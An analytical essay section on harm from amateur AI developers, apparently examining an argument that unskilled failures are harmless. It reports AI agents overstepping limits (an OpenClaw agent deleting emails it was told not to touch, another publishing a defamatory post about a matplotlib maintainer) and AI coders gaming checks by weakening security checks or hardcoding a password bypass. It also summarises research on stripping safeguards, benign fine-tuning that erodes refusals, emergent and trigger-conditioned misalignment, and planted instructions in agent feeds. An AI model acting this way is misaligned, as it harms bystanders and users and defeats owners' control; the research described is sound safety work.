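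GPT-4chan is an early case of an altered model being deployed in public. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher took GPT-J, an open-weight model from the volunteer research group EleutherAI, and fine-tuned it on more than 100 million posts from a section of the message board 4chan notorious for racist abuse. He then used the model to run bots that posted there, and by his account they wrote about 15,000 messages in a day. Hundreds of researchers signed a statement condemning him, and Hugging Face blocked downloads of the model.

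The harm seems to have been modest, since the bots were adding abuse to a forum already full of it. Kilcher was not unskilled, since he had a doctorate in machine learning, and GPT-J had no real safety training to remove. The case mainly shows how little of the work he had to do himself. EleutherAI had supplied the model and 4chan's users had supplied the training examples, so Kilcher only had to combine them.

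The evidence of harm is much stronger for image models. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes (realistic fake pictures of identifiable people). Most were on Civitai, a site where users share image models, and they had been downloaded just under 15 million times since November 2022. Of more than 2,000 models examined closely, 96% targeted women. Some of these women were celebrities, but others were Instagram users without large followings. Many of the models seem to have been intended for sexual images, which Civitai's rules ostensibly forbid.

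The makers of these models adapted powerful open models such as Flux, which are easy to fine-tune, to a particular person's face, so they did not need to know how to build an image generator. The study did not record how skilled each maker was or how many pictures users went on to produce. But a model designed to make sexual pictures of a woman without her consent is already a threat to her, and each download lets another stranger make them. Each case may be small compared with a global catastrophe, but there are tens of thousands of these models, and the researchers think they found only a fraction of the total.

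There is little evidence about the effects of altered text models. 10a Labs found 1,643 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended one. It classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious because their makers had designed them for purposes such as hacking or fraud. This classification is based on the software's purpose, not on whether it has harmed anyone. General-purpose chatbots were the most common type, at 37% of projects.

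NPR's examples of misuse are anecdotes. In a chat room supporting the Islamic State group, someone claimed to have used an uncensored model to research how much explosive it would take to destroy a skyscraper. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted AI to make scam calls got a recommendation for a tool that strips safeguards. NPR doesn't mention a victim in either case. Some cases of criminals using open-weight models in break-ins are better documented, but the harm is small compared with the tens of millions of downloads.

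Part of the reason must be that altered text models are hard to observe. They run on private computers, so no company can see what people ask them, and a phishing email doesn't show which model wrote it, whereas a deepfake at least shows whose face it uses. But a wave of serious attacks would probably have left more traces than this, even if investigators could identify the model in only a few of them. Most likely, nearly all users want something legal or at least minor, and the models have so far added little to what a determined criminal could already do. Better models could add more.

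### Why people make them

People who make these models also have legitimate reasons. Commercial models sometimes refuse harmless requests, which is annoying for a novelist writing a murder scene and a more serious problem for someone defending a computer network. Noam Schwartz, the head of an AI security company, told NPR that models without safeguards are useful for cybersecurity research and catching criminals. A terrorism researcher suggested that the police could use them to simulate attacks. AISI lists other advantages of open weights in general, including privacy and not depending on a provider that might change or withdraw the model.

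Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing safeguards, told NPR that a very small set of companies now decides what AI may say, and that keeping unrestricted models from everyone except the powerful would "lock in power structures forever". He regards criminal use as an unavoidable consequence of AI being a tool.

His worry about who sets the rules is reasonable, but his remedy is crude. Refusals to discuss a controversial subject and refusals to help with a nerve agent rely on much the same mechanism, so a tool that suppresses it tends to remove both. Users can't easily remove only the first kind, and the tool's developer can't choose who uses it.

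### Safeguards that are harder to strip

If safety training only hides dangerous knowledge, a developer might do better to leave that knowledge out of the model. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with documents related to biological threats filtered out. The simplest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. In another version, a small classifier checked the documents flagged in the last phase and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

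The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats, with no noticeable loss of other abilities. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pre-training, have tended to fail within a few dozen steps (each step is one adjustment of the weights). The filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text.

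That is a lot of effort for a hobbyist but not for an institution, since 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion the models were trained on. An attacker would also have to know which texts to collect. Filtering therefore makes power depend partly on skill again, as in the first premise. An amateur who can remove a model's refusals with one command can't teach it a subject it never learned the same way.

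Later work has tried to make relearning even harder. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training that actively pushes a model away from the unwanted subject during pre-training, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for something dangerous. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. It is an open question whether this works in a model hundreds of times larger.

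Results on filtering the training data of specialised biology models are mixed. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) warns that attackers may still be able to recover what filtering removed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that leaving out viral proteins made models worse specifically at tasks involving viruses, and that larger models were affected most. The paper calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard developed so far, but describes protecting open-weight models as an unsolved problem.

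The most serious weakness of filtering is that a model can still use the missing information if it is supplied later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models relevant material, as a search tool would, the models could use it. An additional safeguard helped against this, but nothing the team tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that human experts are better than novices at finding answers online, so a model that lacks knowledge of a subject may also be worse at searching for it. Nobody seems to have tested this directly in large models.

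Filtering also works better for some dangers than others. It can work for a narrow body of knowledge that few users need, such as how to make a virus more transmissible. But no filter could remove a model's ability to write a fraudulent business letter while leaving its ability to write a polite one, and the skills needed to repair software overlap with those needed to attack it.

Finally, a company has to filter its data before training a model, and nothing it does now can change the models it has already published. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). By late October, Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the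 Firefox browser into working attacks on versions without those fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

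## Developers who break a model's safety by accident

Some developers weaken a model's safety training accidentally, often without noticing, unlike the hobbyists who strip out its refusals on purpose. Their mistakes test the argument's second premise, that when an unskilled developer fails, the system is inert. If the premise is right, a botched training run should produce a model that writes nonsense or can't do its job.

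### Harmless data that weakens refusals

A company that wants a chatbot with a particular style or speciality often fine-tunes an existing model on examples. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether models still refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's hosted service and the open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat using Meta's official recipe. They used three popular public datasets. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about pictures.

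They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. After a single pass through the harmless data, the share of answers with the worst score had risen in every case:

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
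| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Qi and colleagues report that the models remained good at harmless tasks and that their harmful answers were of high quality. A developer could get this result by following the instructions correctly, but carelessness made it worse. Larger adjustments at each training step or smaller batches of examples generally led to more harmful answers.

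Newer models have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used only harmless data to make 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Eighty-four of these versions complied with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points more often than the original model did. The version that complied most often, based on Ministral-8B, did so 91.7% of the time, compared with 24.3% for the original.

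The effect depended heavily on the kind of training data. In the main set of experiments, 1,600 Alpaca examples weakened refusals in all 21 runs, by a median of 22 points. School maths problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals unchanged, though the maths problems raised harmful compliance in one model, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 points. Repeating the same training with a different random seed could also change compliance by as much as 26 points.

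Maths data may not be safe even for the other models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that the same maths problems substantially weakened safety in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although that model's refusals held up in Cao and colleagues' runs. Different training settings could explain the disagreement, but developers can't tell from the data alone whether their model will stay safe, so they have to test it after training.

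To see what had changed inside the models, Cao and colleagues also built a probe, a simple classifier that could tell harmful requests from harmless ones from the original model's internal activity. They then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Using activity at the end of the user's request, the probe worked about as well as before in all 138 versions, including those that complied with most harmful requests. But just before the answer began, it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals.

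After fine-tuning, the model could therefore still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but whatever turns that distinction into a refusal had weakened. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a different method. Fine-tuning plausibly weakens refusal because every example in a collection like Alpaca shows the model doing what the user asked, which strengthens the habit of complying.

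A hosting company can screen customers' data for harmful examples, but screening doesn't help when the data contains none. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) makes this point about GPT-4o. Mixing in examples of refusals is a better precaution. When Qi and colleagues added 250 refusals to the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of worst-scoring answers fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. Adding 1,000 did no better, and the rate remained about four times its level before fine-tuning.

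These test results don't show that anyone was hurt. A model that fails to refuse causes harm only if a user asks for something dangerous and acts on the answer, and a determined criminal can download an uncensored model anyway. The people most at risk are probably users who weren't looking for an uncensored model. Qi and colleagues give the example of a tutoring chatbot for schoolchildren whose makers assume that the original model's safety training still works.

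### Narrow bad data and broad bad behaviour

Training on bad examples can weaken a model's refusals and also make it misbehave in unrelated conversations. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users in these examples had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not mention the flaws. The resulting model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley's team discovered the effect by accident and called it emergent misalignment.

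Two controls helped narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect. In the original tests, models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes did not show it either. The flaws alone therefore did not seem to be enough to cause the effect, and the apparent intention behind them seemed to matter.

The reported rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Betley's team found them 20% of the time on eight questions it had picked for their interesting results, but 6% of the time on 48 questions it had fixed in advance.

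Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, comparing versions trained on insecure and secure code. GPT-4o again became more misaligned, scoring 23 percentage points higher on a test of deception. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed the effect in both training runs, and three others showed it in one. When asked to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust, the DeepSeek model trained on secure code wrote that it would "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun.

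The two consistently affected open models were very large, with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had only 70 billion. They trained eight open models on each of 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. If a behaviour appears in a share $r$ of the original model's answers and $r'$ of the fine-tuned model's, the shift is

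$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

so that 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models were the least affected, although Qwen3.8's near-zero score may only mean that the training method barely reached parts of its unusual design. Insecure code produced no misaligned answers at all to Betley's eight questions, averaged over the eight models, but it did increase discrimination.

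Training a model on bad advice has stronger effects than training it on bad code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and the matching sets of correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones, and developers who only skim their data are more likely to miss them. In a later study of several models, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), models trained on bad advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time.

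An amateur is probably less likely to cause broad misalignment by accident than to weaken a model's refusals. Researchers had AI models write most of the datasets that caused it, and made sure that nearly every answer was bad. When Wang and colleagues used text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

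Researchers disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues found patterns in GPT-4o's internal activity that they interpret as misaligned characters, including a "toxic persona". Strengthening the toxic persona pattern made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that the model takes on an evil character. In their experiments, the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be worse the more closely a question resembled the training data, as measured inside the original model. Rewriting the same content in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average.

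*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) adds that details as minor as the length of the answers can change the results. The effect is real, but nobody can yet reliably predict from a dataset whether it will occur.

Several remedies work on the usual tests. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models normally learned the task before they became misaligned, so in five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early could avoid the misalignment and keep at least 90% of what the model had learned. Wang and colleagues used further training on just 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), which is aimed at companies that offer fine-tuning as a service, got its best results by mixing specially selected safety data into the customer's training data.

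But a model can pass a safety test and still be misaligned. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and used OpenAI's service to train GPT-4o on the mixture. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the researchers told it to answer in a code template like those in the training data, the rate rose to 25%. A model trained on only 20% insecure code reached 22.3% with the same instruction. Training on 10,000 helpful examples after the insecure code, instead of mixing them in, also left some misalignment that appeared only with such cues. So did presenting the insecure code as educational, which had looked harmless in the original experiment.

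A developer who notices the problem, applies a standard fix and runs a standard test may therefore release a model that still misbehaves in the setting it was trained for.

### Clean data that strengthens bad data

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where mixing a few bad examples into a large, clean dataset made them more harmful, although most people would expect the opposite. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on answers that cheated on the marking criteria for simple tasks, each paired with an instruction saying that the only goal was to pass the grading script. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time when the prompt included that instruction, compared with 4.3% for the original model.

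The researchers then replaced 80% of the examples with honest answers to similar tasks, given under an ordinary instruction. The rate rose to 15.7% under the grading-script instruction but was 4.5% under the ordinary one, so a test that used only ordinary instructions would not have shown the change.

Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the bad examples always combine a kind of task with a trigger, here the grading-script instruction. With nothing to compare them with, training mostly links the bad behaviour to the task. Clean examples of the same task show that the task isn't responsible, which leaves the trigger. Their simplified model predicts how much of the unwanted trait will appear when the trigger is present:

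$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned (bad) and clean examples, and $q$ is how closely the clean ones resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L \approx 0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean ones raises it to about 0.76. In the corresponding experiment, where the trait was answering in German and the trigger was a user called Michael, the rate of German answers rose from 0% to 72%. The constants were picked to illustrate the idea, so this close match is not a test of it.

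An amateur who downloads a doubtful dataset, trains a model on it alone and sees nothing wrong might then mix it with good data and make the model misaligned. The clean data usually has to resemble the bad data for this to happen. With maths problems as the clean data, the misalignment rate was 6.0%, no higher than with the bad examples alone. Clarke and colleagues also made the bad data themselves and tested only small models, so nobody knows how often a carelessly assembled dataset would have this effect.

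### A reversed sign

The reversed reward at OpenAI in 2019 was a real accident rather than an experiment. The team was training a version of GPT-2 to continue passages of text in a style that hired raters liked. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* gives the quantity that the training was supposed to maximise:

$$R = r - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

The first term, $r$, is the rating that a separate reward model predicts people would give. The second term is a penalty that keeps the model close to natural language. In it, $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to the text, $\rho$ is the probability that the original model assigns to it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

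Reversing the sign of the whole expression would have rewarded the model for drifting away from natural language, and it would probably have ended up writing gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The two reversals of the penalty seem to have cancelled out, which left

$$R_{\text{bug}} = -r - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

Training now favoured fluent text that the raters would rate poorly. They had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent.

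This case offers some support for the second premise, since one reversal alone would usually have caused a harmless failure, and it took a second reversal to produce a model that was still capable. The raters were seeing the output while the researchers slept, so the OpenAI team suggested giving raters something like the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line.

Reversed preferences also get into training through the data. People comparing two answers can mark the worse one as better, a mistake that *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes as ubiquitous in human feedback. Scattered mistakes add noise without reversing the whole objective, but a consistent bias could do more damage. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes reward models trained on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial answers in which the harmful answer was marked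 as better. The reward models' judgements on unrelated questions changed more than those of language models trained on the same pairs. A developer who used such a reward model to train a chatbot would reward the wrong answers even if the code had no bugs.

### Why ability survives these mistakes

All these mistakes change what the training encourages but, like the deliberate removal of refusals, leave most of the model's existing ability intact. The new examples don't work against that ability, since bad medical advice is still written in good English and insecure code still runs. But ordinary training examples seldom include refusals, so they do little to preserve the model's tendency to refuse.

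Measurements of the damaged models fit this account. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 2% to 5% of the time. Their answers scored 93 to 95 out of 100 for coherence, compared with 93 for the untouched model. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, average scores on tests of knowledge, maths and following instructions changed by less than two percentage points in six of the eight models.

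### Broken models and random errors

Some botched training runs produce worse models. The share of coherent answers fell in all eight of Domingues and colleagues' models. It fell by 26.5 percentage points in Qwen3-8B but barely fell in the two newest models. Ministral-3-14B, which became the most misaligned, also lost 6.7 points on the ability tests, so some of its bad answers may have been plain mistakes.

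Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward models for giving wrong answers. The models grew more incoherent as training went on, so the researchers selected versions from before this had gone too far. Qi and colleagues found that extra passes through the Alpaca data did not necessarily make a model more harmful, probably because too much training also made it worse at answering harmful requests.

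These studies can't show how often careless developers end up with incoherent models, because researchers measuring misalignment generally set incoherent answers aside. Incoherence may well be the usual result of a serious mistake. But a developer who asks an incoherent model a few ordinary questions will notice the nonsense and start again. Weakened refusals don't show up in ordinary use, so a model with this flaw is more likely to be released. Even if most failed training runs produce useless models, most of the failed models that reach the public could be capable.

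Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors grew more random, but this may not apply to botched training, because they believe the training objectives were sound for the tasks they used. Where the objective is wrong, they worry that consistent error would come to outweigh random error as models improve. The OpenAI bug fits that description, since the model produced the same kind of text whatever the prompt.

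Emergent misalignment looks much more random. Suppose a model gives a misaligned answer to some question with probability $p$, and count a misaligned answer as 1 and a good one as 0. Then

$$\text{error} = p, \qquad \text{bias}^2 = p^2, \qquad \text{variance} = p(1-p)$$

and the share of the error that comes from variance is $1 - p$. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When a user then mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, so random variation accounts for about 91% of the error on that question.

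A model like this is unlikely to carry out a long plan against anyone, because most of its steps would be harmless. But if 1,000 chatbot users sent that message, about 87 would get a misaligned answer. A developer who tested the message ten times would have a 40% chance of seeing nothing wrong, whereas a consistent fault would show up on the first attempt.

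## Amateur agents and apps that harm people unintentionally

A developer can also do harm without training or altering a model. They can connect a model that works as its maker intended to an email account, a customer database or the open internet, and fail to control what it does or who can reach it. If unskilled developers' failures are harmless, as the argument's second premise holds, most of these projects should break down before they affect anyone. By 2026, two kinds of amateur project were common enough to test this: personal agents, and apps written almost entirely by AI.

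### OpenClaw

ChaosGPT could do little damage in 2023 because it was a weak agent with access to almost nothing. OpenClaw, a free program that went viral in early 2026, gave ordinary people a more capable agent with far more access. According to the United Nations University, earlier agent software required users to write code, but anyone who could type a WhatsApp message could use OpenClaw.

*Agents with agency* (2026) calls these agents "stupidly simple". A timer starts the agent, and a chat channel connects it to its owner. It can rewrite its own standing instructions and use the computer in any way a person can. The difficult part is the model, which somebody else supplies.

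By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and its documentation recommends an encrypted connection for access from elsewhere. Many owners put it on the public internet anyway. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 exposed copies by 31 January 2026. Less than two weeks later, *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) reported more than 135,000. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of about 500,000 in late March, and attributes the exposure to faulty settings, cloud hosting and some owners' deliberate choice. These counts may not be comparable, so the rate of growth is uncertain.

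An attacker who takes over an exposed agent gets whatever access its owner gave it. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports on a scan by the security company SecurityScorecard. The company found exposed control panels at 28,663 internet addresses and judged that attackers could take complete control of 12,812 of the machines.

There is less evidence that attackers did so on a large scale. OECD's *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* (2026), an entry in a public AI incident monitor, states that researchers confirmed active exploitation and data breaches in several countries. But an AI wrote that summary, and the explanation below it refers only to researchers demonstrating an attack. University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes a flaw that let a malicious web page take over a visitor's agent, but reports no confirmed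 widespread exploitation. The flaw also affected owners who had never exposed their agent to the internet, so the mistake was in OpenClaw itself. Its developers released a fix in late January, which protected only the owners who installed it.

### The agent that attacked a volunteer

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a free charting library that programmers download about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, rejected the change because the project requires a human who understands each contribution. The agent then searched the internet for information about him and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. Shambaugh points out in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post presented invented details as fact.

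The agent's owner came forward anonymously a few days later and described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The owner had told it to find bugs, submit fixes and blog about its work. When the agent reported a comment from someone, the owner usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". By this account, the owner did not order the attack or read it before it appeared.

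The agent's personality file contained a description of it as a "scientific programming God" and instructions not to "stand down" when it was right and to champion free speech. The main limits in the file were not to be an asshole and not to leak private information. In a follow-up, Shambaugh noted that the file contained none of the tricks people normally use to get around a model's safety training.

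As a precaution, the owner ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the owner's personal data out of its reach. But nothing comparable protected the strangers the agent wrote to, and it could publish posts without the owner's approval. The owner also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

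Nobody knows for certain that this was an accident. Shambaugh gave a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the owner directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person wrote the post or prompted it by hand. The agent's speed and later apology suggest an accident, but there are no logs of what the owner told it, and the owner kept it running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh's odds seem reasonable, although they depend partly on the word of the owner, who has a reason to play down their own role.

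The agent's account went quiet after Shambaugh asked the owner to shut it down. He had called the attack "ineffectual", but thought a similar one would work today against the right person. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, about a quarter of commenters on the dispute sided with the agent. The harm seems to have been limited, but Shambaugh was a bystander who had never agreed to take part in the experiment, and the agent worked well enough to research him and publish the result.

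### An expert's inbox

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. It deleted hundreds of emails anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* gives her explanation. The same task had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the session exceeded the amount of text the model could handle at once, so the software compressed the earlier part, and the agent lost her instruction to wait. She had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in its files, though she may have missed one. Asked whether she had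 been testing the agent's limits or had made a rookie mistake, she answered "Rookie mistake tbh", and added that she had become overconfident.

Yue was highly skilled in safety research, but her only protection against the agent deleting her emails was a sentence in a chat. If the agent had been able to read messages but not delete them, losing that sentence would have done no damage. Setting such a limit is ordinary computer administration, and expertise in alignment doesn't guarantee that someone will think of it.

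Only the developer lost anything in her case, but a similar mistake inside a company can affect more people. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* describes an internal agent at Meta that posted an inaccurate answer without approval. An employee followed its advice, and staff could temporarily see sensitive data they weren't authorized to see.

These cases make it harder to blame such accidents on amateurs in particular, but they don't show that experts make the same mistakes as often. Showing that would require knowing how many experts and amateurs run agents and how many of each have accidents.

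### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in early 2026 as OpenClaw was spreading. Its founder wrote publicly that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it and had an AI build it from his idea of the technical design. In this way of working, called vibe coding, the user describes an app in ordinary language and the AI writes it, often without anyone reading the code.

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains how the security company's researchers got into the site's database within minutes while browsing as ordinary visitors. The site stored its data with Supabase, a popular hosting service. A Supabase app can safely include a database key in the code of its web pages if the developer has also set rules for which records each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone who found the key could access the entire database.

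Anyone who found the key could read the login tokens of 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. Some of the conversations contained keys to users' OpenAI accounts, so Moltbook's mistake put those accounts at risk too. Strangers could also edit posts to plant instructions for thousands of agents to read. Moltbook's team closed the last gap a little over three hours after Wiz first made contact. Wiz doesn't report any misuse of the data before then, though another researcher had independently found the same hole.

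Moltbook's count of 1.5 million agents was much less impressive than it looked, because only about 17,000 people owned them, an average of 88 each, and nothing stopped a person from posting as an agent. 404 Media similarly called Moltbook a prime example of how people overhype agents. The leak still exposed real people's email addresses.

### How often AI-written apps are insecure

A Wiz researcher told Fortune (2026) that the company had found the same simple exposure in many other vibe-coded apps. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) made the most careful attempt to measure how common such flaws are, in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. They collected 9,041 apps from GitHub in which at least 90% of the code was written by either Anthropic's Claude Code or Lovable, a service aimed at people who don't program. They picked 200 at random from the 984 web apps that were online.

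Four combinations of AI tools searched each app for flaws, and another agent tried to confirm each one with a harmless test. Two of the researchers then reviewed every remaining candidate and kept it only if both judged that an attacker could exploit it. They found 1,186 flaws in 182 of the 200 apps (91%), and rated about two thirds of the flaws critical or high in severity. The most common problem, affecting 64% of the apps, was a failure to check whether someone had permission to see or do something. One healthcare platform exposed a large volume of customer information this way.

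Some of the mistakes were basic. One app logged people in without asking for a password, because the AI had left itself a note to add that check later and never did. In another, the AI followed the user's written guidance to hide a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet. Deng and colleagues traced only nine flaws to insecure instructions like this one, though they would have missed any instructions that users typed into a chat and didn't save. They attributed 63% of the flaws to the AI, the user or both not knowing what security required.

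### Whether the AI was to blame

Deng and colleagues checked that AI had introduced every flaw they counted. But AI had written nearly all the code in these apps, so it would have introduced nearly all the flaws even if it were a better programmer than most people. To show that AI makes apps less secure, a study would have to compare AI-written apps with similar apps written by humans. The closest Deng and colleagues come is to cite industry figures in which failures of permission checking affect 3.74% of applications. They warn against comparing this directly with their own 64%, because the two datasets cover different kinds of software and rely on different methods of finding flaws.

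*Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) cites a finding by the security company Veracode that nearly half of AI-generated code contained vulnerabilities. That figure has no comparison with human-written code either.

Human programmers make the same mistakes. SC Media's *Vatican's 'Click to Pray' app leaks personal data of hundreds of thousands* (2026) reported in July that anyone with a browser could read the names and email addresses of more than 700,000 users of a prayer app. That is about 20 times as many email addresses as Wiz found at Moltbook, and the report does not attribute the leak to AI.

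In other cases AI did write the app, but the damage came from how its maker published it. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that Red Access, an Israeli security company, found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items built with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data. Some of the tools made apps public by default.

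Something similar happened with Grok Build, a feature of the Grok chatbot that turns a request into working software and publishes it from the same chat. In November 2026 the security company Claroc reported 35,578 Grok Build apps that anyone could open without signing in. *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that many were harmless, but one held a hospital staff roster and another a clinical briefing on a patient in intensive care. Perfect code would not have protected that patient, because the app showed the briefing to anyone who opened the link. The apps later went offline, according to *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

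When a researcher reported in 2025 that missing database rules left Lovable apps open to strangers, Lovable disputed the official record of the flaw. According to Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the company's position was that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data. That may be contractually correct, but a customer who chose Lovable because they can't program is unlikely to know that these database rules exist.

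Without AI, most vibe coders would have built nothing, rather than hiring a professional or writing a better app themselves, so they would have had no customer data to lose. For the people whose data leaks, it therefore makes little difference whether the AI is a worse programmer than a professional.

### Why these failures reach the public

The harm in all these cases depended mainly on what the system could access and who could use it. Granting either kind of access takes no skill. Connecting a real inbox is as easy as connecting a test one, and creating a public link takes no more work than creating a private one. Restricting access afterwards takes some knowledge, and an amateur may not realise that there is anything to restrict.

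Amateurs who build apps by trial and error also tend to fix the harmless failures and leave the dangerous ones, which are harder to notice. If an app doesn't load, its maker sees the problem at once and keeps asking the AI to fix it until it loads. But an app that lets strangers read its database still appears to work, so its maker has no obvious reason to ask for a fix.

Fixing visible errors can even add security flaws. Deng and colleagues traced 100 of the flaws they studied to fixes that made an error disappear by weakening a security check. In one app, the login system kept failing, so the AI added a way around it with a password written into the code. Contrary to the second premise, this repair turned a harmless failure, in which nobody could log in, into one that could cause harm.

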